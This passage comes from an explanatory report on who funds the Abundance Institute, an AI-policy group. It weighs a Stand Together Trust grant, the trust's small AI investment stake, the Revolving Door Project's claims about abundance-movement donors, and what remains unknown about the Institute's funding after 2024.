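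The trust also has a small financial stake in AI. In 2024 it put $4.5 million into Trust Ventures AI Fund, an investment partnership that it owned almost entirely. Its share was worth $6.3 million at the end of the year, about 2 percent of the trust's assets. The stake may be relevant to the Institute's arguments for lighter AI regulation, but it is so small that it is unlikely to be the reason for a grant of nearly the same size.

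Whether the Institute has responded to the "Koch-backed" label is unconfirmed.

### The Revolving Door Project and the leaked documents

The Revolving Door Project, a progressive watchdog group, published a report on the abundance movement's funders on September 4, 2025, the day an abundance conference opened in Washington. In the press release, *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), the group's researcher Henry Burke argued that most of the movement's supporters did not mind appearing at conferences beside organizations funded by technology magnates, "oil barons" and firm backers of Trump. The release does not name the Abundance Institute, and whether the full report discusses it is unconfirmed.

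Burke's point about shared conference stages is weaker evidence than a grant list, since people often speak alongside groups whose donors they have never met. Jeff Hauser, the project's executive director, instead charged that since the book *Abundance* came out in March 2025, wealthy people and groups with an interest in deregulation had rushed to attach their existing agendas to a fashionable idea. The Institute had chosen its name and opened to the public about a year before the book appeared, so it doesn't fit that timeline. It better fits his description of the agenda, because its founders had been arguing for lighter regulation since well before they adopted the word "abundance."

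Dylan Gyauch-Lewis of the Revolving Door Project reported larger sums in *New Documents Detail Nine Figure Silicon Valley–Funded Abundance Movement*, an article about leaked funding documents. Gyauch-Lewis wrote that one document put funding from three billionaires at $260 million a year: $120 million from the former hedge fund manager John Arnold, $100 million from Steve Ballmer, formerly of Microsoft, and $40 million from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. The documents concern Zack Rosen's Abundance Network, which planned to organize in all 50 states, and are not evidence that any of the three men gave money to the Abundance Institute.

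### Other donors and later years

Chilson has testified in Congress, and the House asks witnesses from outside government to disclose federal grants, federal contracts and foreign government payments related to the subject of the hearing. What he reported on his forms is unconfirmed, so they cannot yet be used to determine whether the Institute has received government or foreign money. The Stand Together Trust grant would not normally appear on them, because the rule does not cover private American donors.

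The sources of the remaining $1.4 million or so in the Institute's 2024 revenue are also unknown. Some may have come from the public, since the Institute collects gifts through its donation page, *Abundance Institute*, where it tells donors their money will help startups, entrepreneurs and policymakers. Grants from the Charles Koch Foundation or DonorsTrust are possible but unconfirmed. DonorsTrust manages accounts from which donors recommend gifts to charities. Its grant list names the charities but not the donors, so an entry for the Institute would confirm a grant without identifying whose money it was.

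The biggest gap is the period after 2024. According to Civic Intelligence, the trust signed its 2024 return on November 17, 2025. On the same schedule, its 2025 grants would become public around the end of 2026. They should show whether the $5.7 million was a one-time gift to start the Institute or the first of several.
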